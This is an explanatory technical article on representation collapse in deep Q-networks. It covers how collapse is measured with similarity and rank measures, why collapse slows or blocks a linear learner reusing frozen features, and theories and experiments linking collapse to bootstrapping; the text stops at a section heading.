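# Representation collapse in deep Q-networks and the reuse of their features

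## Deep Q-networks and the features they learn

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that predicts how much reward will follow each action an agent could take in its current situation. The agent, a program that plays a game or controls a machine, usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. DQNs are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) named the network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and trained it to play Atari video games with only the screen image as input.

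Training a DQN takes a lot of computation and careful tuning, so researchers would like to reuse what a trained network has learned. Its hidden layers turn each situation into a list of numbers, called features, and a last linear layer computes the predictions from them. In principle, a learner that needs much less computation could reuse the features for a related task and learn only a new last layer. *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* (Sathish, Goyal and Diddigi, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that has learned to carry an object to one spot. If the spot then moves slightly, retraining the whole network would be wasteful.

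A trained DQN may give nearly the same features to very different situations, which is called representation collapse. This becomes over-generalisation when the task requires a learner to tell those situations apart. A simple learner that has only these features to work from may then learn very slowly or fail.

### States, actions and values

At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. Chance may affect both the reward and the next state. In Mountain Car, a small control problem that researchers often use for testing, the state consists of the car's position and velocity. In Atari games, a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave the network the last four frames together.

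Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the return from time t is

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decorrelation*, Mavrin, Yao and Kong (2019) use a discount factor of γ = 0.99 for Atari, so a point earned 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point earned now.

The optimal action value Q\*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that had these values would not need to plan ahead, since it could simply pick the action with the highest value in each state. The values obey the Bellman equation, which ties each one to the values one step later:

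Q\*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q\*(s′,a′) ]

Here E is an average over chance, and the maximum runs over the actions in the next state. Q-learning turns the equation into a learning rule. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and after every step it makes the change

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The learning rate α sets the step size, and the bracket is the target minus the current estimate. Suppose the estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 3, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, the error is 1.7, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 2.17.

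The 3 in this example is itself an estimate, and early in training probably a poor one. Training towards a target that contains the learner's own estimate for the next state is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step instead of waiting for the game to end. When the estimates are stored in a table, Q-learning still converges to Q\*, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Agents usually meet the first condition with an ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. Q-learning is called off-policy because its update estimates the value of the best policy even while the agent follows a different one.

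### From a table to a network

A table learns about each state separately. Two Breakout screens with the ball one pixel apart deserve almost the same values, yet experience with one screen would leave the table's entry for the other untouched. Mnih and colleagues call the tabular approach "totally impractical" for this reason. A DQN replaces the table with a function Q(s,a;θ), whose parameters θ serve all states at once. Training minimises the loss

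L(θ) = E[ (y − Q(s,a;θ))² ],  where  y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′;θ⁻)

If s′ ends the episode, y is just r. The parameters θ⁻ belong to the target network, an older copy of the network used to compute the targets. Gradient descent treats y as a constant and adjusts only θ. Without the copy, every update to θ would also change the targets. Mavrin and colleagues refresh the copy every 10,000 frames. Between refreshes the problem resembles ordinary regression, but each refresh changes the targets, whereas in supervised learning they stay fixed throughout training.

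The other addition is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′). Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew random batches of 32 from them for each update. This lets a single transition serve in many updates. It also avoids training on runs of consecutive frames, which look alike and would pull the network in one direction. By mixing old experience with new, replay also dampens the feedback loop between the policy and its training data. If the network favours moving left, most new data will come from the left side of the screen, and when that preference flips, most will come from the right. Mnih and colleagues warn that such loops can trap the parameters in a poor solution or even make them diverge. Because the old transitions come from earlier versions of the policy, replay needs an off-policy rule such as Q-learning.

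### Features and head

The Atari network of Mavrin and colleagues takes in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, lead to a last hidden layer of 512 units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The 512 outputs for a state s are its state features, written φ(s). (In the 2013 paper, whose last hidden layer had 256 units, φ stands for something else, the preprocessing of the frames.) The final layer is linear, with one output for each action:

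Q(s,a) = φ(s)·w(a)

The vector w(a) holds the output weights for action a, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding the products.

The formula separates the hidden layers from the last one without changing the network, and this separation connects DQN with an older practice. Before deep networks, most successful applications of reinforcement learning to images and speech combined hand-designed features with a linear value function. In *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Parr and colleagues (2016) interpret a deep network with a linear output layer as a feature encoder followed by linear value function approximation. The hidden layers produce the features that people used to design. It makes sense to call φ(s) the network's representation of the state, because the output layer receives no other information about the state. If two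 states have identical features, they receive identical values for every action, whatever the output layer's weights. The output layer, usually called the head, is then a linear learner whose features change during training.

A small example from Song and colleagues shows how much a linear learner depends on its features. The state is a number x that never changes. One action earns a reward of x at every step, and the other earns −x. The best policy repeats the first action when x is positive and the second when x is negative, for a discounted total of |x| / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, taking the first action and then following the best policy is worth 20 at x = 2 and 16 at x = −2. A linear learner whose only feature is x must give these two states opposite values, so it cannot be right about both, even though x alone is enough to predict the next state and each action's reward linearly. The learner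 cannot construct |x| from x, but if it is given |x| as a second feature, it can represent the values exactly, as x + 9|x| for the first action and −x + 9|x| for the second.

### What a linear learner does with fixed features

Once φ is fixed, Q-learning has only the weight vectors left to adjust. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the linear learner computes the error

δ = r + γ max_a′ φ(s′)·w(a′) − φ(s)·w(a)

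and makes the change

w(a) ← w(a) + α δ φ(s)

Each update changes only the weights for the chosen action. For a game with 18 actions, the network just described has 9,216 output weights and roughly 1.7 million parameters in the hidden layers, so training only the output weights avoids most of the computation needed for learning. The agent still has to run each state through the hidden layers to obtain φ(s). Sathish and colleagues use a version of the linear learner that also has no replay buffer or target network and updates once after each step.

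Because states share weights, an update at state s also changes the value of the same action at another state u, by α δ φ(s)·φ(u). If each state had its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 everywhere else, the dot product would be zero for any two different states, and the learner would be equivalent to a table with a separate entry for each state and action. If all states had the same features, each action would have a single value for the entire game. Useful features lie somewhere in between. Most of what the learner finds out about one Breakout screen should carry over to another in which the ball is one pixel away. But two screens with the ball in the same place may need different actions, even though they look much alike, if the ball is rising in one and falling towards an uncovered gap in the other.

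A DQN can predict well with features that are much too similar for a new learner, because its head has trained along with them. Suppose two states have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and an action is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The weights (0, 10) give both values exactly. During training, the features can become more similar while the weights grow to compensate. This does not change the loss, which depends only on the product of the features and weights.

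If we discard the head and start again from zero weights, an update at the second state adds a multiple of (1, 0.1), which raises the value of the first state almost as much as that of the second. The next visit to the first state then removes most of the gain. The right weights still exist, but the learner approaches them in small steps. Sathish and colleagues argue more generally that over-generalisation may do little harm to the DQN, because its head adapts, but still make learning difficult for a linear learner.

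Features can also fail when the task changes. A network learns its features on a source task, and researchers reuse them on a target task. Suppose the source task is a grid world, a toy problem in which the agent steps from cell to cell towards a goal, with four rows, four columns and the goal in the bottom right corner. The cell in row 2, column 3 and the cell in row 3, column 2 are both three steps from the goal. From either one, moving right or down takes the agent one step closer, and moving up or left takes it one step further away. Each action therefore has the same value in both cells, so a DQN could give them identical features, which may even be efficient, and still predict every value correctly. If the target task moves the goal to the top right corner, the first cell is two steps away and the second is four. Their values now differ, and no head can produce different values from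 identical features.

### Test beds and ways of training

Atari 2600 games are the best-known test for DQNs. An emulator supplies colour images of 210 × 160 pixels, and each game has between 4 and 18 legal actions. Because training on these games takes a lot of computation, Young and Tian built miniature versions of five of them, described in *MinAtar* (2019). They wanted to keep the games' general mechanics while making the representation easier to learn. The screen shrinks to a 10 × 10 grid with a separate channel for each kind of object. In Breakout, for example, the ball, the paddle and the bricks each have their own channel (*Revisiting Rainbow*, 2020). A network trained on MinAtar therefore does not have to discover objects among pixels, which matters when interpreting results about the features it learns. MinAtar is also more random than the usual Atari set-up. By default, it repeats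 the agent's previous action with a probability of 10%, whatever the agent has just chosen (*Grid-to-Graph*, 2021).

The control problems are smaller still. In Mountain Car the agent can push left, push right or not push, and it receives −1 for every step until the car reaches the top of the right-hand hill. The engine is too weak for the car to climb directly, so the car must first rock back and forth to gain momentum. *Revisiting Rainbow* ends an episode after 200 steps if the car has not reached the top. In Lunar Lander the agent fires the engines of a simulated craft to land it on a pad. The state is a short list of quantities such as position, speed and tilt. Grid worlds are the simplest, and they allow a researcher to choose the features by hand and compute the correct values exactly.

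Experiments on these tasks also differ in where the data come from. In online training, the agent learns while it acts, so its current policy determines what data it collects next. A DQN with a replay buffer still trains online because the agent keeps adding new experience to the buffer. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which changes how the learner samples from the buffer, presents replay as a tool for online agents. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and collects no new ones. If the network overestimates the value of an action that is rare in the data, the agent cannot correct the error by trying the action, and bootstrapping can spread the error to earlier states. Findings about features in one setting therefore may not hold in the other.

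Features can be reused frozen or fine-tuned. When they are frozen, the hidden layers keep their weights from the source task and only a new head trains. The head is often linear, but it can also be a small network with its own hidden layers, which can combine the old features in new ways. Fine-tuning continues to train all the layers on the target task. Each update takes about as much computation as in the original training, but features that had become close together can move apart again.

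## How collapse is measured and what it does to a linear learner

Researchers measure collapse by running a network on a sample of n states and stacking the features it produces into a matrix Φ. Each row of Φ is the feature vector φ(s) of one state, and each column lists the outputs of one of the network's d feature units across the sample. Some measures compare rows, some compare columns, and others count the independent directions in the matrix. A network can look collapsed on one measure and healthy on another, so it matters which measures predict problems for a linear learner.

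### Comparing states and comparing units

The simplest way to compare two states is to take the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors:

cos(s,u) = φ(s)·φ(u) / ( ‖φ(s)‖ ‖φ(u)‖ )

Here ‖φ(s)‖ is the length of the vector. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are orthogonal, or at right angles. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) defines orthogonality as 1 minus the average absolute cosine over all pairs of states. It is 0 when all the vectors lie along one line.

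Sathish and colleagues use the Pearson correlation instead. It is the cosine that remains after subtracting from each vector its own mean across units, m(s):

corr(s,u) = Σₖ [φₖ(s) − m(s)] [φₖ(u) − m(u)] / √( Σₖ [φₖ(s) − m(s)]² · Σₖ [φₖ(u) − m(u)]² )

Adding 10 to every unit in both states leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged but pushes the cosine towards 1.

Other work compares units. Mavrin and colleagues compute the covariance between units k and l,

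cov(k,l) = (1/n) Σₛ [φₖ(s) − mₖ] [φₗ(s) − mₗ]

where mₖ is the mean of unit k across states. The covariance is positive when the two units tend to rise and fall together. Their training penalty is the average squared covariance over all pairs of different units.

Similarity between states and similarity between units are closely related. If cₖ is column k of the feature matrix, then

Σₛ Σᵤ ( φ(s)·φ(u) )² = Σₖ Σₗ ( cₖ·cₗ )²

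Wang and colleagues prove this by changing the order of summation. Each squared inner product on the left is a double sum over units of φₖ(s) φₖ(u) φₗ(s) φₗ(u). If we sum over the states first, the sums over s and u each give cₖ·cₗ, so each term becomes (cₖ·cₗ)². Mavrin, Graves and Chan (2019), in *Efficient decorrelation of features using Gramian in Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity to save computation, an idea they take from Bengio and Bergstra. A layer of 512 units has 262,144 inner products between units, while a batch of 32 states has only 1,024 between states.

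A penalty on similar units is not necessarily a penalty on similar states. The sums of squared dot products over units and over states are equal, but both include each vector's product with itself, which a penalty normally leaves out. For example, if two states have features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the states are orthogonal, but the first two units are copies of each other, which is wasteful. Both sums equal 5. For the states, all of this comes from each state's product with itself, while for the units, 2 of the 5 come from the duplicated pair. If three states instead have features (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the units are orthogonal, but the first two states are identical. No learner using these features could tell those states apart, which can make a task impossible.

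When Mavrin, Graves and Chan rewrite their penalty on units in terms of states, the diagonal terms reappear:

Σₛ ‖φ(s)‖⁴ + Σ_{s≠u} ( φ(s)·φ(u) )² − Σₖ ( cₖ·cₖ )²

Minimising this reduces the overlap between states, but it also favours short feature vectors and units with large outputs. These aims conflict. During training on the Atari game Seaquest, the feature vectors became shorter and the overlap fell, but so did the variance of the units, even though the last term pushes it up.

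Centring also matters, because the identity concerns raw inner products and applies to covariances only if each unit already has a mean of zero across states. The units in the three-state example are orthogonal, but after we subtract their means they have a correlation of −1, because one is on exactly when the other is off. The Pearson correlation between states instead subtracts each state's mean across units.

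Finally, squaring removes the sign. Sathish and colleagues want to reduce only positive correlation, so they penalise the average signed Pearson correlation, which allows negative pairs to cancel positive ones. If eight of 16 states have the features (1, 0) and the other eight have (0, 1), the correlation is 1 within each group and −1 between the groups. The average over all 120 pairs is −1/15, or about −0.07. This is the lowest average possible for 16 vectors, yet the features distinguish only two groups of states.

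### Counting directions

Rank measures use all the states together. The singular values of Φ, written σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, describe how far the feature vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their squares are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ, the n × n table of inner products between the states' feature vectors. The rank of Φ is the number of singular values above zero. In a real network, many singular values are tiny but not exactly zero, so a useful count needs a cut-off.

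Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the cut-off relative to the total. Their effective rank is the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, define feature rank as the number of singular values of Φ/√n that exceed a fixed threshold ε. Dividing by √n keeps the singular values from growing with the sample size. If all the features shrink by a factor of 1,000, the effective rank stays the same, but the feature rank may fall to zero. Lyle and colleagues wanted to detect this because the features of some agents do shrink towards zero. Sample size limits both measures, since a matrix with 32 rows cannot have a rank above 32 however many units the network has. Lyle and colleagues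 used 5,000 states.

Papers name these measures inconsistently, so their rank figures are comparable only if the formulas match. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Kumar and colleagues' definition. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) also reports an "effective rank" with a 99% cut-off, but squares the singular values first, and *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) calls that squared version "feature rank". In *Mind the Phase*, a study of walking robots, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) discard only numerically negligible singular values, divide each remaining value by the sum of those remaining to get a share pᵢ, and compute exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which equals k when k directions have equal shares. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, report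 this entropy-based rank together with the stable rank, Σσᵢ² / σ₁². The stable rank responds mainly to how far the largest direction dominates, while the entropy-based rank is more sensitive to how many smaller directions remain.

Wang and colleagues also define diversity, which, unlike the measures above, depends on the states' values. For each pair of states, they scale the difference in value and the distance between the feature vectors by their respective maximums, divide the first by the second, and cap the ratio at 1. Diversity is 1 minus the average ratio. It is high when states with similar values have different features, which a new task may require. However, it fails to detect when two states with exactly equal values have identical features, because their ratio is still zero.

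A more direct test trains the whole network on new targets. Lyle and colleagues define target-fitting capacity as the error that remains after a fixed amount of such training. This test takes far more computation than computing a rank. It also allows the hidden layers to change, so it does not measure how well a linear learner could do with frozen features.

### An example in which the measures disagree

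Suppose three states have the features (11, 10, 10), (10, 11, 10) and (10, 10, 11). Each vector has an inner product of 321 with itself and 320 with either of the others. The Gram matrix therefore has eigenvalues 961, 1 and 1, and the feature matrix has singular values 31, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between two states | 0.997 |
| Pearson correlation between two states | −0.5 |
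| Covariance between two units | −0.11 |
| Exact rank | 3 |
| Effective rank, 99% of the sum of singular values | 3 |
| Same rule with squared singular values | 1 |
| Entropy-based rank | 1.31 |
| Stable rank | 1.002 |
| Feature rank with ε = 0.01 | 3 |
| Feature rank with ε = 1 | 1 |

The disagreement arises because the large shared part, (10, 10, 10), dominates the cosine and the largest singular value, while the Pearson correlation and the covariance subtract it. A network whose units cannot output negative numbers can easily produce such a shared part, because any unit that is ever active has a positive mean. If we subtract each unit's mean across the three states, the singular values become 1, 1 and 0, and the entropy-based rank rises from 1.31 to 2 even though the exact rank falls from 3 to 2.

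Whether these features are good enough depends on how the learner finds its weights. The weights 21/31, −10/31 and −10/31 give the three states values of exactly 1, 0 and 0, and other weights can give them any other three values. A learner that solves for the weights directly would have no difficulty, but one that takes small gradient steps would need thousands of them.

### Values that a linear learner cannot express

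A linear learner's values for one action across the sample are Φw(a). If Φ has rank r, these values can vary in only r independent ways, however long the learner trains. For example, if a single feature unit outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three states, the learner's values for those states must be proportional to 1, 2 and 3.

Kumar and colleagues measured this loss directly in grid worlds, where they could compute the optimal values Q\* exactly. At successive points in training, they fit a linear function of the network's features to Q\*. The error of this fit rose steadily as the rank collapsed, and by the end of training the network could no longer predict Q\* at all.

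Full rank is an unrealistic standard for large tasks. An Atari game has far more than 512 states, so even the best 512 features cannot linearly represent most possible value functions. A linear learner only needs features that can represent the values of its own task, at least approximately. A network could lose many directions without affecting any task of interest, but losing even one could do harm if the next task depends on it. A low effective rank is also weaker evidence of lost capacity than a low exact rank, because the directions below the cut-off still exist and a learner can use them by giving them large enough weights.

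Lost rank also has two forms. In one, states have identical features, so no head can separate them. In the other, the features are distinct but lie in few directions, as with 1, 2 and 3, and a small nonlinear network could still separate the states.

### Values that it can express but finds slowly

An update at state s changes the value of the same action at another state u by α δ φ(s)·φ(u), and the value at s itself by α δ ‖φ(s)‖². If the two feature vectors have the same length, the change at u is the change at s multiplied by their cosine. In the three-state example, a step size of 1/321 corrects the whole error at the first state and moves the other two values 320/321 as far in the same direction, even though the Pearson correlation is −0.5. A penalty on Pearson correlation controls how far an update spreads only indirectly, because the spread depends on the raw inner product.

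To see the effect on learning speed, consider ordinary regression, in which each state has a fixed target value. Let e be the list of errors across all the states. One step of gradient descent on the sum of squared errors changes it to

e ← ( I − α ΦΦᵀ ) e

where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − αλ. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, because the errors grow if α exceeds 2/λ_max. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue then determines how long the slowest part of the error lasts. Their ratio is the conditioning of the problem.

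With eigenvalues of 961, 1 and 1, a step size of 1/961 removes an error shared by all three states in one step. Differences between the states' errors shrink by only about 0.1% per step, so reducing them to 1% of their original size takes roughly 4,400 steps. The same holds for the gap between the values of two actions if the learner updates both actions equally in every state. The learner quickly learns which action is better on average, but takes much longer to learn in which states the other action is better.

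Mavrin, Graves and Chan ran a small regression experiment of this kind. The target was x₁ + 2x₂, and in one condition the two inputs had a correlation of 0.99. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are then 1.99 and 0.01. At the step size they used, 0.01, the error in the sum of the two weights halves after about 35 examples on average, while the error in their difference takes about 6,900. The learner therefore moves quickly towards weights of (1.5, 1.5), then slowly to (1, 2). Its predictions are already nearly right at (1.5, 1.5) because the two inputs are nearly equal. Bad conditioning does little harm when the target values hardly depend on the slow directions, which may be true of a network's source task even if it is not true of its target task.

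In the experiment, a method that decorrelates the inputs learned faster than ordinary gradient descent. But it also learned faster when the inputs were already uncorrelated, so decorrelation cannot fully explain the speedup. The method also replaces the weight vector with a matrix whose rows add up to the weights, and with two inputs, that alone doubles the effective step size.

A second test used linear Q-learning on Mountain Car with features from tile coding, which covers the state space with overlapping grids and turns on one feature per grid. These features have little correlation, so Mavrin, Graves and Chan added copies of existing features to increase it. The copies don't change what the learner can express, only how fast it learns in different directions. With the copies added, decorrelation shortened the episodes and made the results less sensitive to step size. This supports the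 argument about speed, but the correlation here was between units, and the features did not come from a trained network.

### The grid-world demonstration

Sathish and colleagues illustrate the effect of correlation between states with a 4 × 4 grid world, in which a linear Q-learner has to reach a target cell in as few steps as possible. They gave the learner one of two feature sets, both encoding the agent's current position. With the first set, the average correlation between states was 0.89, and the learner failed to find even a mediocre policy. Its episodes, which were capped at 100 steps, stayed long. With the second set, the average correlation was −0.07, and the learner soon found short paths to the target.

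We can estimate how much slower learning should be with a correlation of 0.89. Suppose the 16 feature vectors have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.89. (This equals the Pearson correlation if each vector also has a mean of zero across its units.) The Gram matrix then has 1 on the diagonal and 0.89 everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue, for errors shared by all the states, is 1 + 15 × 0.89 = 14.35. The other 15, for differences between states, are 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, so the ratio is about 130. With a step size of 1/14.35, gradient descent on all 16 states at once needs about 600 steps to reduce the differences between states to 1% of their original size. If the features were orthogonal, one step of size 1 would be enough.

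The penalty is smaller for a learner that updates one randomly chosen state at a time, as long as the targets are exact. Since every vector has length 1, the learner can use a step size of 1. On average it then needs about 670 updates with the overlapping features, more than nine times the roughly 70 it needs with orthogonal ones.

The second feature set may have been one-hot, with a separate unit for each of the 16 states. The Pearson correlation between any two states would then be −1/15, which rounds to the reported −0.07. If so, the demonstration compares highly correlated features with ordinary tabular Q-learning, which is an easy standard to meet in a world of 16 cells.

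An average cosine of 0.89 also doesn't show why the first learner failed. The 16 vectors with equal cosines have full rank, so a linear learner could succeed with them given enough training. But the average would also be 0.89 if 15 of the states had identical features and the sixteenth had a cosine of 0.12 with each of them. The rank would then be 2, and the learner would have to treat 15 of the 16 cells alike. The demonstration shows that a linear learner can fail with highly correlated features, but not whether it fails because learning is slow or because the features have lost information.

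### Remedies, and the effect of bootstrapping

If slow learning is the problem, several methods can fix it without retraining the network. Least squares, for example, solves for the best weights directly instead of approaching them step by step. Mavrin and colleagues note that linear reinforcement learning methods commonly invert a matrix to improve conditioning. For 512 features, that matrix has 262,144 entries, so the learner becomes somewhat more complex and needs more computing resources.

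Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the units uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. It stretches the directions with small eigenvalues so that gradient descent learns equally fast in every direction, but it also amplifies any noise in the stretched directions. In the example with 16 states, subtracting the average feature vector would be enough to equalise the learning speeds. The remaining 15 directions all have the eigenvalue 0.11, so they can share a single, much larger step size. The learner then needs an extra constant feature, because the centred features cannot raise the values of all the states by the same amount.

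None of this helps when the features lack the necessary information. If φ(s) and φ(u) are equal, they remain equal after any transformation, and if the features span only two directions, a linear transformation cannot produce a third. Mavrin, Graves and Chan prove a related result for their method, which learns a decorrelating transformation together with the values. The transformation does not change the lowest error the method can reach.

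Bootstrapping complicates these calculations, because the targets of a Q-learner move when its weights change. For a fixed policy, Lyle and colleagues give the average direction of the weight update as

Φᵀ [ R − ( I − γP ) Φw ]

where R lists the expected rewards and P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. In ordinary regression, the factor I − γP would be absent. Suppose that every value is too high by 1. The targets are then too high by γ, and the learner registers an error of only 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and no terminal states, the rate for shared errors in the 16-state example falls from 14.35 to about 0.14, close to the 0.11 that governed differences in the regression. The ratio of 130 therefore does not carry over to Q-learning as an estimate of speed.

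The matrix Φᵀ(I − γP)Φ is also not symmetric in general, so errors can grow before they shrink. Mavrin, Graves and Chan cite a proof that if the features have full rank and each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it, the corresponding matrix is invertible, so the learner has a single solution. Q-learning does not meet the weighting condition, because it learns about the greedy policy from data that another policy collected, and the greedy policy changes as the values do. A linear Q-learner may therefore fail to converge even with full rank and good conditioning.

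## Theories of why the features collapse

Some compression of features is normal. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits gives similar features to images with the same label, which usually helps it generalise. A theory of collapse in DQNs has to explain why the compression would go further than the task allows. The best-known theory is that bootstrapping causes the collapse. Other proposed causes are changing targets, missing rewards and units that stop responding to any input. Some researchers report the opposite problem, that DQNs generalise too little from one state to another.

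### Repeated fitting in a kernel model

Kumar and colleagues divide training into rounds. In each round, the learner computes targets from its current value estimates and fits new estimates to them. A DQN does roughly this whenever it refreshes its target network. To simplify the analysis, they assume a fixed dataset and a fixed policy, so the targets in round k are

yₖ = R + γPQₖ

They then replace the network with kernel regression, which predicts each value from the targets of similar examples. A matrix G holds the similarity between every pair of examples, and a penalty of strength c discourages predictions that vary sharply. The new estimates are

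Qₖ₊₁ = G(cI + G)⁻¹ yₖ

Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue g, the new estimates keep a fraction g/(g + c) of the target. The penalty is a proxy for stopping gradient descent early. Gradient descent learns the directions with small eigenvalues last, so a short round of training leaves them partly unlearned.

The effect is easiest to see in pure self-regression, where the reward is zero, γ is 1 and every state leads back to itself. Each round then fits the learner's own previous predictions. With c = 1 and three directions that start at equal strength, the signal shrinks as follows:

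| Rounds | g = 10 | g = 1 | g = 0.1 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.031 | 0.000006 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.467 | 0.004 | 0.000000005 | 1 |

Ordinary regression would apply these fractions only once. Here, each round starts from what the previous one left, so the losses multiply.

Real bootstrapping differs because the reward enters the targets again in every round. If the estimates start at zero, then after k rounds they equal AMₖR, where A = G(cI + G)⁻¹ and

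Mₖ = I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹,  with  S = γPA

Kumar and colleagues prove that the smaller singular values of Mₖ keep shrinking relative to its larger ones along an infinite sequence of rounds. The effective rank of Mₖ therefore cannot rise along that sequence, though it may rise between those rounds. If S is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, the ratios of smaller to larger singular values fall in every round. The proof assumes that S is a normal matrix, which means that its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A version that counts eigenvalues instead of singular values holds for almost all matrices.

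The theorem doesn't determine how far the rank falls, and the rank might not fall at all. If we keep the three directions above but set γ to 0.99 and let a reward arrive in every round, the singular values of Mₖ start at 1, 1 and 1. After five rounds they are 4.10, 1.92 and 1.10, and they approach 10, 1.98 and 1.10. The smaller values shrink relative to the largest, but the effective rank stays at 3 however long training continues. New reward keeps replacing what the fitting removes, so self-regression exaggerates the loss of rank.

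Mₖ describes how rewards turn into values and is not a feature matrix. The kernel stays fixed throughout, so the model has no learned features that could collapse. Kumar and colleagues treat the feature matrix of a real network as the practical counterpart of S, which is a plausible analogy but not part of the proof.

### Deep linear networks

Features do change in their second model, a deep linear network. This is a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them:

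Q(s,a) = W_N W_{N−1} … W₁ x

Here x is the input that describes the state and action, W_N is the head, and W_φ, the product of the other matrices, computes the features. The network has at least three matrices, so W_φ is the product of at least two.

Large singular values of W_φ tend to change faster than small ones. Suppose a direction passes through two feature matrices with strengths a and b, so that its overall strength is σ = ab. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. If a and b are equal, σ grows at a rate proportional to σ itself. In general, the rate is proportional to

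(σ²)^(1 − 1/(N−1))

multiplied by how strongly the loss pulls in that direction. With three feature matrices (N = 4), this is σ^(4/3). Suppose two directions start at 1 and 0.1 and the loss pulls equally on both. By the time the larger one reaches 8, the smaller one has only reached 0.22, so the ratio has risen from 10 to 36. With two feature matrices, both would grow eightfold and the ratio would stay at 10. The rank then falls only if the loss pulls harder on the larger direction. The same rule also applies in reverse. If the loss calls for smaller features, the large singular values can shrink faster than the small ones, which makes them more equal.

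The derivation assumes that gradient steps are infinitesimal and that the feature matrices start balanced, so that neighbouring matrices have the same singular values. Kumar and colleagues do not apply the second assumption to the head, because doing so would force the features to have rank 1 from the start.

To connect one round to the next, they need to describe what gradient descent prefers. They do not know the exact form of this preference, so they assume that each round ends at the minimum of

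‖Q − yₖ‖² + λₖ × (effective rank of W_φ)

with λₖ above zero. In self-regression, the network could copy its old weights and fit the targets perfectly. But a slightly worse fit with a lower rank may give a smaller total, and the next round then starts from that lower rank.

Rewards and transitions can push the other way by making the targets more complex than the previous estimates. Let cₖ be a limit on how much rank they add in round k. If the network can represent its targets exactly, then

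rank after k rounds ≤ initial rank + Σ cⱼ − Σ ‖Qⱼ − yⱼ‖ / λⱼ

The second theorem applies when the estimated values are nearly correct for the policy. The targets then differ only slightly from the previous estimates, and cₖ is zero. The rank cannot rise in that round, and it falls if the network does not fit its targets exactly. The features can therefore lose rank close to the solution that training aims for. But the result covers only one round, because the update may move the network away from the solution again.

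Most of the argument depends on the assumed penalty on effective rank. The growth of large singular values makes this penalty plausible but does not prove that it exists. Kumar and colleagues tried to estimate cₖ on Seaquest, leaving out the reward. The estimate was mostly negative in one pair of runs and small or positive in another, so transitions do not always counteract the fall in rank.

### Tests that remove bootstrapping

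The theoretical models are so simple that experiments with real networks are stronger evidence. Kumar and colleagues changed one part of training at a time to see which changes prevented collapse.

In a 16 × 16 grid world, the rank of the features still collapsed when the network was reinitialised at the start of every round. This rules out a poor initialisation or damage that builds up in the weights as the only cause. It also raises a problem for the deep linear account, in which a low rank passes from one round to the next through the weights, because a reinitialised network inherits only the targets. The kernel account fits this result better, because in that account the loss of rank passes through the targets.

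The next experiment kept the policy fixed on five Atari games, so the network evaluated one policy instead of trying to improve it. The effective rank still fell, both with 5% of the recorded data and with 20%. Collapse therefore requires neither the maximum in Q-learning's target nor a changing policy.

Training the network on Monte Carlo returns, the discounted rewards that actually followed each recorded action, removes bootstrapping. On the same five games, the effective rank of a network trained this way instead rose and then levelled off.

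However, Monte Carlo returns differ from bootstrapped targets in two ways. They contain none of the network's own estimates, and they stay the same throughout training. A further grid-world test separated these differences by letting the policy change and training the network in each round on the current policy's exact values, computed with a table. The targets still moved, yet the rank did not fall significantly and even rose with longer training. This is the best evidence that bootstrapping itself matters, although it comes from a small task and a network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

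### Where bootstrapping is not enough

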